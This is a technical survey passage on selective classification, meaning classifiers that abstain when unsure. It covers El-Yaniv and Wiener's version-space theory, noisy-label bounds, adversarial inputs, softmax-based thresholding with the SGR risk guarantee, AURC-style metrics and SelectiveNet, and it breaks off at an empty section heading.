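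Their learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if "Yes" and "No" are never wrong. Since a learner whose program always outputs "I don't know" would be reliable, they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a small share ε of inputs. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's terms, selective risk must be zero and coverage at least 1 − ε.

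For each part, Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples, and it answers only when they agree. The lists stay manageable because each part is a very simple formula. The goal can be much harder to reach for other kinds of rule. Kivinen showed in 1990 that even rectangles require exponentially many examples (recounted in *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). El-Yaniv and Wiener's main contribution was to work out how much coverage is possible, and under what conditions.

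### Answering only where all hypotheses agree

A hypothesis is a candidate rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The learner starts with a fixed class F of hypotheses. In the noise-free case, one hypothesis in F, called f\*, gives the right label for every input. The learner doesn't know which one it is, but can discard any hypothesis that gets a training example wrong. The hypotheses that remain form the version space.

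El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy takes any hypothesis in the version space as f. It sets g(x) = 1 if all hypotheses in the version space give x the same label, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a post office charges extra for parcels at or above some weight, and a machine has to learn the limit from five examples. Parcels of 1, 3 and 4 kg went at the standard rate, and parcels of 7 and 9 kg were surcharged. Each hypothesis is a possible limit, and those that fit the examples are above 4 kg and no higher than 7 kg. All of them put a 2 kg parcel at the standard rate and an 8 kg parcel at the higher one, so the machine classifies both. Some put a 5 kg parcel at the standard rate and others at the higher one, so the machine abstains. If future weights are spread evenly between 0 and 10 kg, coverage is 70%.

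Accepted answers are never wrong because the version space always contains f\*. Since f\* labels every input correctly, it fits the training examples and so belongs to the version space. If all hypotheses in the version space agree on x, they give the same label as f\*, which is correct.

No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more often. Suppose another strategy also answers for the 5 kg parcel. Limits of 4.5 kg and 6 kg both fit the five examples, but they put this parcel at different rates. The strategy has the same examples whichever limit is correct, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong under one of the two limits. The same argument applies to any input on which two hypotheses that fit the examples disagree.

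A user who can tolerate some errors can have the machine answer a random share of the disputed inputs. If the true limit is 5 kg and f uses 5.5 kg, a machine that always answers misclassifies 5% of parcels. If it answers for a random half of the parcels between 4 and 7 kg and for all the others, coverage is 85% and selective risk is 2.9%. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this kind of mixture to prove that a curve of points between perfect and ordinary learning is achievable.

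### Coverage from a finite sample

More examples narrow the disputed interval. For a single limit on a line and any continuous distribution of weights, m random examples leave an interval that contains, on average, at most 2/(m + 1) of future inputs. This bound is a third with five examples and less than 2% with a hundred.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a general bound for any finite class. If the class contains |F| hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

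coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The proof starts with any group of hypotheses whose region of disagreement, where at least two members differ, covers more than a share ε of inputs. The whole group survives training only if all m examples miss this region, because any example inside it would eliminate at least one member. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|F| groups, so the chance that any such group survives is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

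With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, so coverage is at least 92.8%. With 10,000 hypotheses, the bound is above zero only with more than about 6,900 examples. Ordinary learning is much less sensitive to the size of the class. In the noise-free case, the standard bound on the error rate of a classifier that always answers is (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / m, which is 1.2% for 10,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples.

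Some classes need this many examples. Suppose each hypothesis labels a different one of n inputs positive and the rest negative. A negative example then eliminates only one hypothesis, so the learner must see a large part of the n inputs before it can answer for most of the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this class to show that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor in general. The parcel machine does much better than the bound because one example can eliminate many possible limits.

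### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier in the plane divides the inputs with a straight line. There are infinitely many lines, so the bound for finite classes does not apply. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no bound of this kind can hold for every distribution.

Their counterexample has training points spread along two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line running between them. A new point on the right-hand arc, between two training points, lies slightly to the left of the segment joining them. Some line therefore classifies every training point correctly but puts the new point on the same side as the left-hand arc, while the true line puts it on the other side. This happens for every new point, so the learner abstains on all of them and coverage is zero, however many examples it has.

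Such arrangements are unusual. The share of rejected inputs depends on how many training examples it takes to determine the version space. In the parcel example, the 4 kg and 7 kg parcels are enough, and dropping the other three would not change the version space. In the arcs example, the number keeps growing with the sample size. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian distributions in k dimensions, this number grows only like a power of log m, and the share of rejected inputs shrinks at least as fast as (log m)^(k²) / m, up to a factor that depends on k and δ.

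The bound is encouraging in two dimensions but not in many. With a million examples, and leaving out the extra factor, the bound on the fraction of inputs rejected is about 3.6% for k = 2. For k = 10 it is about 10¹⁰⁸, and a bound above 1 guarantees no coverage. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the bound guarantees nothing for them, although real coverage may be much better than the bound.

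The learner can apply the strategy without listing all the lines. To test an input x, it adds x to the training set with a positive label and checks whether a line can still separate the two classes, then repeats the check with a negative label. If both checks succeed, two surviving lines disagree about x, and the classifier abstains. Fast algorithms exist for these checks.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy can give very different results from thresholding a confidence score. Suppose the training points (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative, and (1, −1) and (1, 1) are positive. The natural boundary is the line x = 0, and a common confidence score is the distance from it. The training points are at distance 1, while a new point at (50, 100) is at distance 50 and so scores very high. But the line x = 0.9y also separates the training points, and it puts the new point in the negative class. El-Yaniv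 and Wiener's strategy abstains because the two lines classify the new point differently.

### When the labels are noisy

Perfect learning is impossible if the labels are noisy. When a tenth of all parcels carry the wrong label at random, even the true limit will disagree with a tenth of the labels. Let f\* now be the hypothesis in F with the lowest error rate on the distribution. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener instead aimed for a classifier that does at least as well as f\* on the inputs it accepts. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015), Wiener and El-Yaniv set a stronger goal, which the same method achieves. The classifier should give the same label as f\* on every input it accepts, which they call pointwise competitiveness.

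The learner can no longer discard a hypothesis for one mistake, since f\* itself may get some training examples wrong. It therefore finds the hypothesis f̂ with the fewest training errors and keeps every hypothesis whose training error rate is within 2σ of f̂'s. As before, it answers only where all the hypotheses it has kept agree. The margin is based on

σ = 2 √( 2 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m )

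where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a limit on a line and 3 for straight lines in a plane.

A standard theorem implies that training error rates are, with high probability, within σ of the true ones. In that case,

training error of f\* ≤ true error of f\* + σ ≤ true error of f̂ + σ ≤ training error of f̂ + 2σ

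The middle step holds because no hypothesis has a lower true error than f\*, so the learner keeps f\* with probability at least 1 − δ/2. If it does, and all the hypotheses it keeps agree on x, the classifier gives x the same label as f\*.

This safety requires a wide margin. For a threshold on a line and δ = 0.05, 2σ is about 23 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 2.6 with a million.

How much this reduces coverage depends on how widely the remaining hypotheses disagree. The disagreement coefficient θ measures this disagreement. Steve Hanneke introduced it to study how many labels a learner needs to request. For a given r, some hypotheses differ from f\* on at most a share r of inputs. The disputed region is where at least two of these hypotheses disagree, and θ is the largest possible ratio of its probability to r. For a limit on a line, the nearby hypotheses extend a share r on each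 side of f\*, so the disputed region has probability of up to 2r and θ = 2. For the two arcs, θ is infinite, because each line that cuts off a tiny piece of an arc differs from f\* on very few inputs, but the pieces together cover both arcs.

The coverage bound also needs an assumption about noise, because a hypothesis can have almost the same error rate as f\* and still give different labels on many inputs. Wiener and El-Yaniv assume that if its error rate is higher by s, it differs from f\* on at most a share β₁s^β₂ of inputs, where β₁ is at least 1 and β₂ is between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier is pointwise competitive and

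coverage ≥ 1 − β₁ θ (4σ)^β₂

Suppose each parcel's label is wrong with probability 10%. A limit that differs from f\* on a share u of parcels then has an error rate 0.8u higher than that of f\*, so β₁ = 1.25 and β₂ = 1. The bound guarantees at least 87% coverage with a million examples, but guarantees nothing with 10,000. Chen's *Selective Prediction* (2017) uses the same coefficient to derive a bound for labels without noise, which guarantees almost 99% coverage with 10,000 examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rejected share shrinks like 1/m in the noiseless bound and at best like 1/√m in Wiener and El-Yaniv's.

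### Testing for disagreement in practice

To apply the noisy version to an input x, the learner can find the hypothesis with the lowest training error among those that give x the opposite label from f̂, instead of examining every hypothesis it has kept. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the difference between this hypothesis's training error rate and f̂'s the disbelief index. If the index is at most 2σ, the learner has kept a hypothesis that labels x differently from f̂, so the classifier must abstain.

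Here is the index for some new parcels, using the same five examples. The best limit, such as 5.5 kg, makes no training errors.

| New parcel | Label from the best limit | Training errors after forcing the opposite label | Disbelief index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | standard | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 2 kg | standard | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 5 kg | standard | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 8 kg | surcharge | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
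| 9.5 kg | surcharge | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

In the noise-free case, the machine rejects only parcels with an index of zero. The index can also serve as a confidence score, which gives a whole risk-coverage curve.

When no line separates the two classes, finding or even approximating the line with the fewest training errors is computationally hard. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore used a support vector machine that penalises training errors heavily as a substitute. To force the opposite label on x, they added x to the training set with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. The index varied a lot from sample to sample, so they computed it on eleven random resamples of the training set and took the median.

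El-Yaniv and Wiener tested the disbelief index on six medical data sets, using 100 training examples in each of 500 repetitions, and compared it with rejecting the inputs closest to the decision boundary. With linear classifiers, the disbelief index gave lower error rates on five data sets and no clear difference on the sixth, a hepatitis data set. On the Pima data set, the distance rule never got the error rate below 8%, however many inputs it rejected, while the disbelief index steadily reduced it to zero. Wiener and El-Yaniv later found that the index had an advantage on all six data sets with a more flexible, non-linear support vector machine.

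These experiments support the index as a way to rank inputs, but they don't test the guarantee. With 100 examples, 2σ is greater than 1 even for a classifier that splits a line at one point, so the threshold in the theorem would reject everything. The method is also slow, since it has to retrain the classifier for every new input.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The zero-error proof for the noise-free case requires only that f\* is in the class and gives the right label for x and for the training examples. Because the proof does not involve probability, it holds for any x, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm. An attacker who can send a parcel of any weight can make the machine abstain by choosing 6 kg, but cannot make it give a wrong answer. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, make this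 point for both attacks and changes in the distribution. They also prove that no learner can guarantee the right label for any input outside the region where all classifiers in the version space agree.

Only the coverage guarantee needs identically distributed data. Random training examples make disputed inputs rare among future random inputs, but an attacker can choose a disputed input every time. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on rejections is possible for arbitrary test inputs.

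Coverage falls less when the size of the attacker's change is limited. If an attacker can change a parcel's weight by up to 1 kg, only parcels between 3 and 8 kg can end up in the disputed interval, so coverage falls from 70% to 50% at worst. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, assuming that inputs follow a bell-shaped or similar distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. An attacker who can move inputs by an L2 distance of η can then push at most a fraction of about 2η into the disputed region, plus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. For η = 0.05, the 2η term is about 10% of inputs.

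So far, a label has counted as correct if it is correct for the altered input. If someone takes 4 kg out of an 8 kg parcel, the machine is correct to charge the standard rate for the remaining 4 kg, even though the original parcel required a surcharge. Balcan and colleagues also consider the case in which the prediction must match the original input's label. Their learner then reports a radius within which the guarantee holds. For a parcel that now weighs 8.5 kg, the radius is 1.5 kg. If an attacker can change the weight by less than 1.5 kg, the original parcel must have weighed more than 7 kg, so it also required the surcharge.

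### Why the guarantee does not carry over to images and deep networks

The noise-free assumption does not hold for real images. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no single right label, and people make mistakes when they label training data. One mistake can be enough to invalidate the proof. If the true limit for parcels is 5 kg but the 7 kg example is mislabelled as standard, the hypotheses that fit the data now put the limit between 7 and 9 kg, and all of them wrongly classify a 6 kg parcel as standard.

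The noisy version of the theory allows for such mistakes, but its guarantee is much weaker against an attacker. The classifier gives the same label as f\* wherever it answers, so it repeats the errors of f\*. Since f\* is only the best hypothesis on average, it can be wrong on many altered images that almost never occur naturally, without affecting its average error rate.

Even without noise, f\* has to be in the class. Nobody knows whether a given network design has any setting of its weights that labels every image correctly, including every slightly altered one. A larger class is more likely to contain f\*, but its functions can also disagree on more images. If a network can fit the whole training set plus one new image with either label, the version space contains functions that disagree about that image, and the classifier has to abstain. Wiener and El-Yaniv note that their classifier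 cannot overfit however rich the class is, but that with a rich class it may abstain on every input. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to run their algorithm efficiently for neural networks.

A deep classifier is usually one trained network, which is a single hypothesis. Its softmax response can be high for an image that other networks that fit the training data equally well would label differently. A vote among several networks would restore the guarantee only if it covered the whole version space and had to be unanimous. Wiener and El-Yaniv give the example of an f\* that differs from every other hypothesis on just one input. If that input is rare, the training set will probably not contain it, so all the other hypotheses may remain in the version space and outvote f\* there. An attacker could search for that input.

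## Thresholding a deep network's softmax score, 2016 to 2018

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of answering only where all surviving hypotheses agree was impractical for the deep networks that became standard in image recognition in the 2010s. Even the disbelief index requires retraining for every new input, and training one of the networks that Geifman and El-Yaniv used in 2017 a single time took 250 passes through 50,000 images.

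Wiener and El-Yaniv had noted that the strategy may also abstain on every input if the hypothesis class is very flexible. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017), which links the abstention rate to the disagreement coefficient, still assumes a finite VC dimension. A network that can fit any labels on its m training images has a VC dimension of at least m. The margin 2σ in the noisy version of the theory is then more than 7, although no error rate can exceed 1.

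Training a few networks and checking whether they agree is an approximation that takes less computation, but Geifman and El-Yaniv considered even this too computationally demanding at the time. Researchers instead used a score that a single trained network already produces.

### From raw outputs to a score

A network with k classes ends with k raw outputs z₁, …, z_k, which can be any numbers. Softmax turns them into

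p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_k))

and the softmax response is the largest p_i. Suppose the raw outputs for a photograph are 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "deer". Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing by the sum gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network answers "cat" with a score of 0.84.

Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in the raw outputs can change the score a lot. Raising the output for "cat" from 3 to 4 raises the score to 0.94, and doubling all three outputs raises it to 0.98. The score does not depend on whether the photograph resembles the training data. Any input that produces the outputs 3, 1 and 0 gets a score of 0.84, even random noise.

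### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

The softmax response had been in use since the 1990s, but it had a poor reputation as a measure of confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They trained ordinary classifiers and compared the scores of their right and wrong answers on test data.

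Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. The earlier table of ten digits has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 86%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used three sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each has 10,000 test images.

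| Data set | Error rate | Average score of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The wrong answers had high scores, but usually not as high as those of the right answers. Text classifiers gave similar results, with an AUROC of 82% for judging whether film reviews were positive and 96% for labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles.

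When errors are rare, thresholding a score with a high AUROC can still flag many correct answers for checking. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured what share of the low-scoring answers were errors. Averaged over the possible detection rates, it was 48%, compared with 1.7% for digits checked at random, so about half the flagged digits had been classified correctly.

The scores were much less meaningful as probabilities. When the digit classifier received random noise, its average score was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from correctly classified digits was still 90%, because real digits scored even higher. The approach worked worst on inputs that differed only slightly from the training data. With the newspaper model, the AUROC for telling words in blog posts from words in newspaper articles was only 61%, and the average score on the blog posts was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel left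 adversarial images to a separate paper.

### Softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout

An AUROC measures the quality of the ranking, but a clinic or a post office cannot use it to choose a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted users to name an error rate, such as 2%, and get a threshold that keeps the selective risk below it. They started with an already trained network and compared two scores for it.

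One was the softmax response, and the other was Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani had recently proposed as a measure of uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, running the same image through the network many times with different neurons off each time. It then measures how much the output for the most probable class varies. Geifman's slides on his doctoral work, *Uncertainty Estimation and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, give the settings as 100 runs with a dropout rate of one half.

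The score is minus the variance of these outputs. If the output for "cat" is 0.90 in every run, the variance is zero and the score is at its maximum. If the output is 0.99 in half the runs and 0.81 in the rest, the average is still 0.90 but the variance is 0.0081, so the image ranks lower.

The softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the softmax response was clearly better, with a selective risk of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for Monte Carlo dropout. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which presents a network trained to abstain, again found the two almost equal on CIFAR-10, with selective risks of 2.89% and 2.92% at 90% coverage. The softmax response also needs one run per image instead of 100. Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation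 for why it works.

### Searching for a threshold with a guaranteed risk

Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), needs a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training. It sorts these images by score and tries a threshold that accepts half of them. It then counts the errors among the accepted images and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range left to search, so m images take about log₂ m steps.

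The bound allows for luck. If a threshold accepts n images and e of them are wrong, the observed risk is e/n, but the true risk could be higher. The algorithm looks for the error rate b at which e or fewer errors would be very unlikely. For a chosen small probability δ, b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of at most e errors in n independent answers when each is wrong with probability b. If the true risk is above b, a count as low as e has a probability of less than δ. Statisticians call b the Clopper–Pearson bound.

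With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 500 accepted images and δ = 0.05, the bound b is 0.6%. With five errors among the 500, the observed risk is 1% and the bound is 2.1%.

A search computes several bounds, which raises the chance that at least one fails, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps, k. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. With 1,000 calibration images, k is 10, so each step uses 0.005 instead of 0.05. This raises the bound for five errors in 500 from 2.1% to 2.8%.

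Here are the first four steps of an invented search with 1,000 calibration images, a target of 3% and δ = 0.05.

| Images accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | lower the threshold |
| 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 4.6% | raise it |
| 625 | 10 | 1.6% | 3.4% | raise it |
| 562 | 6 | 1.1% | 2.8% | lower it |

The threshold that accepts 750 images has an observed risk below the target, but the algorithm rejects it because the true risk could plausibly be as high as 4.6%.

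The correction for repeated search is probably too small. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that the bound holds for a fixed threshold. In the search, each threshold after the first depends on errors already counted in the same images, so the algorithm could have chosen any of the 1,000 possible thresholds. Dividing δ by 1,000 would cover all of them, but would raise the bound in the first row from 2.8% to 4.0%. Choosing the threshold on one set of images and computing a single bound on another would loosen the bound less.

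The search also works best when raising the threshold always lowers the risk, which is not guaranteed. In the table of ten digits, selective risk rises from 22% at 90% coverage to 25% at 80%. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that with a badly ordered score, the final bound can be far from the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers such cases. It analyses a rule that takes the lowest threshold that controls the risk on the calibration data, and derives a guarantee from how stable that threshold is when the data change slightly.

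### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with two standard network designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They split each data set's validation images in half, chose thresholds on one half and measured results on the other. All runs used δ = 0.001. In the "top-5" version of ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest outputs.

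| Task | Network | Target risk | Test coverage | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

The last row gives their best-known result, a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet, guaranteed with probability 99.9%, at nearly 60% coverage. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images without abstention. Rejecting 21% of the images brought the error rate on the rest below 1%, although the network would have classified roughly three quarters of the rejected images correctly.

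The printed guarantees look slightly too strong. In the last row, the network accepted about 14,845 calibration images and misclassified about 269. For these counts, the formula gives a bound of 2.2% at δ = 0.001, or 2.3% after the correction for repeated search, but the paper reports 2.0%. The measured test risks on these data sets stayed below the reported bounds, so the problem is more with the strength of the guarantees than with the classifiers.

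The algorithm is still used because it works with any trained classifier and any score. *When should we trust the annotation?* applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra, and *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates it for automatic data labelling. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) cite it as a solution for ordinary classifiers, then develop a rule for language models that stop partway through an answer.

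### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and all future images are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that the classifier and its score are fixed before anyone uses the calibration labels. If engineers had trained the network on the calibration images, it might have memorised their labels, and the error count would be too low.

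An attacker violates the first premise by choosing the inputs. The 99.9% does not protect against this, because it is the probability of drawing a calibration set that gives a valid bound and does not apply to any particular image.

An attacker could exploit the errors that the guarantee allows, even without altering an image. In the ResNet-50 test, a selective risk of 1.9% meant about 280 errors among the roughly 14,800 images the classifier answered. Someone who found one of these misclassified images could submit it repeatedly, and the selective risk on those submissions would be 100%. Adversarial perturbations let the attacker create more such images.

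### One number for the whole curve

SGR gives one point on the risk-coverage curve. To compare scores over all thresholds, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of the selective risks at coverages 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, where n is the number of test images. For the ten digits, the selective risks are 0 five times, then 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10, so the AURC is 0.108.

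No score can bring the AURC to zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because at full coverage it must accept them all. The best possible score would rank the three errors last. The selective risks would then be 0 seven times, followed by 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, for an AURC of 0.065. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, is the actual score's AURC minus this minimum, here 0.043.

For a large test set and an error rate of r, the lowest possible AURC is approximately

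r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

This is about 0.048 for Geifman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, which got 29% of images wrong at full coverage and 6% at half coverage. With a perfect ranking, it would have made no errors up to 71% coverage.

E-AURC was meant to measure ranking quality independently of the classifier's accuracy, but it still partly depends on accuracy. A score that ranks images at random has an E-AURC of about 0.05 if the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, and 0.24 if it is wrong 29% of the time.

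AURC also weights the most confident errors heavily. If the top-ranked image is wrong, that error counts in the selective risk at every coverage, including low coverages, where few other answers dilute it. With 10,000 test images, an error at the top adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposes an alternative, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs rather than by the number accepted. An error at the top then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For the ten digits, AUGRC is 0.09, meaning that 9% of inputs are accepted errors, averaged over the thresholds.

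The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In a comparison of 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six data sets. In one CIFAR-10 example, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC because its competitor had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Why ranking matters and calibration does not

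SGR, AURC and AUGRC use scores only to sort images. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates the difference between ranking and calibration with two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but gives its right answers a score of 0.6 and its wrong answers 0.4.

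Model A is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can reduce its 5% risk because all its scores are the same. Model B is badly calibrated, since its answers with score 0.6 are always right. But with a threshold of 0.5, it answers 40% of the time, all correctly. Its E-AURC is zero, although its AURC of 0.23 is much worse than Model A's 0.05.

Calibration became a prominent concern in the same years. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened even as networks became more accurate. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant T before softmax. With T = 2, the "cat" score in the first example falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The label stays the same because dividing by T does not change which output is largest.

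Some calibration methods, like squaring every score, leave the order of the images unchanged. Temperature scaling can change it, because its effect on an image's top score also depends on the other outputs. Suppose the raw outputs are 3, 0 and 0 for one image and 2, 0 and −8 for another. Without scaling, the top scores are 0.91 and 0.88. With T = 2, they are 0.69 and 0.73, so the second image ranks higher.

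Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling consistently improved the ranking, but Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100 it made the networks much better calibrated and left E-AURC almost unchanged. In their comparison, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks lowered E-AURC the most.

More accurate networks are not necessarily better at ranking their answers by confidence. Among the 523 classifiers, one vision transformer could reach 99% top-1 accuracy while answering 47% of inputs. EfficientNet-V2-XL, another strong network, could not reach even 95% at any coverage, because some of its most confident answers were wrong.

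Geifman and colleagues had found one possible cause of such errors in 2018. They saved copies of a CIFAR-100 network during training and measured how well each copy's confidence scores ranked the test images. For the less confident half of the images, the ranking improved until the end of training. For the more confident half, it was best around the 130th pass over the data, and the final network was among the worst. They suggested that the network learns easy images early, and that later training on hard images spoils the easy ones' scores. They therefore took the label from the final network and, for images with high scores, took the confidence score from an earlier copy. This improved all four confidence scores they tested, including the softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout.

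## Networks trained to abstain: SelectiveNet and what followed, 2019 to 2026

A threshold on the softmax response adds abstention to a network that has learned to classify every image. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed training the classifier and the selection function together, so that the network can concentrate on the inputs it will answer. They compare this to an exam on ten topics where each student chooses five questions to answer. Alice, who studies only the five easiest topics, will probably get a better mark than Bob, who studies all ten. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri first proposed learning the two functions together in 2016.

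### One body and three heads

SelectiveNet starts with a shared body, which can be any standard network without its last layer. Three small networks, called heads, take the body's output. The prediction head f ends in a softmax and gives the label. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if this number is above 0.5. The auxiliary head h is a second classifier of the same form as f and is used only during training.

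Let ℓ be the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a head gives to the true class. For a batch of m images and a target coverage c, training minimises

φ = (1/m) Σ g(x_i)

selective loss = Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) g(x_i) / Σ g(x_i) + λ max(0, c − φ)²

total loss = α × selective loss + (1 − α) × (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

The selective loss adds a penalty for answering too rarely to the selective risk, which is computed with cross-entropy instead of a count of errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32 and α to 0.5.

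Suppose a batch has four images, the target coverage is 0.75, and the prediction head assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 to the true classes. The cross-entropies are then 0.105, 0.223, 0.357 and 2.303. The selective loss depends on what the selection head outputs for each image.

| Outputs of the selection head | φ | Weighted average of ℓ | Penalty | Selective loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
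| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.372 | 0.080 | 0.452 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.228 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 8.000 | 8.105 |
| 0.75 for each | 0.75 | 0.747 | 0 | 0.747 |

If the auxiliary head gives the same probabilities as f, its average loss is 0.747, and the total loss in the first row is 0.5 × 0.452 + 0.5 × 0.747 = 0.60. Training can lower the total by raising g for the first three images and lowering it for the fourth. Without the penalty, answering only the first image would give the lowest loss.

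The selection head also changes what the prediction head learns. In the first row, the fourth image gets only 7% of the weight in the loss for f, compared with 25% in ordinary training. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) points out that such a network never really selects during training, because it only gives each image a soft weight. The paper therefore uses a sampling technique that allows yes-or-no selections and gradient-based training together.

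Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the auxiliary head, the network would overfit to the wrong part of the training set. Early in training, the network has not yet learned useful features, so the images with the lowest losses may have them by luck. The selection head would favour these images, the prediction head would then learn mostly from them, and their losses would fall further. The auxiliary head gives every image equal weight, so the shared body has to learn features that are useful for all of them.

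### Setting the coverage after training

The penalty does not fix the coverage exactly. In the last row of the table, φ is 0.75, but a cut-off of 0.5 would accept all four images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the test images, and networks trained for 95% answered 91%. On average, coverage missed the target by 3.6 percentage points. Softmax response missed by 12 points when Geifman and El-Yaniv chose its thresholds on the training images, probably because a network tends to be more confident about images it has trained on.

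They correct the coverage by running the trained network on n new images and choosing the threshold that a share c of them pass. These images need no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage is then within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the target, or 1.9 percentage points for 5,000 images and δ = 0.05. Geifman and El-Yaniv take this from Hoeffding's inequality, which strictly applies only to a threshold fixed in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same limit for all thresholds at once, so the result still holds.

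### What SelectiveNet achieved

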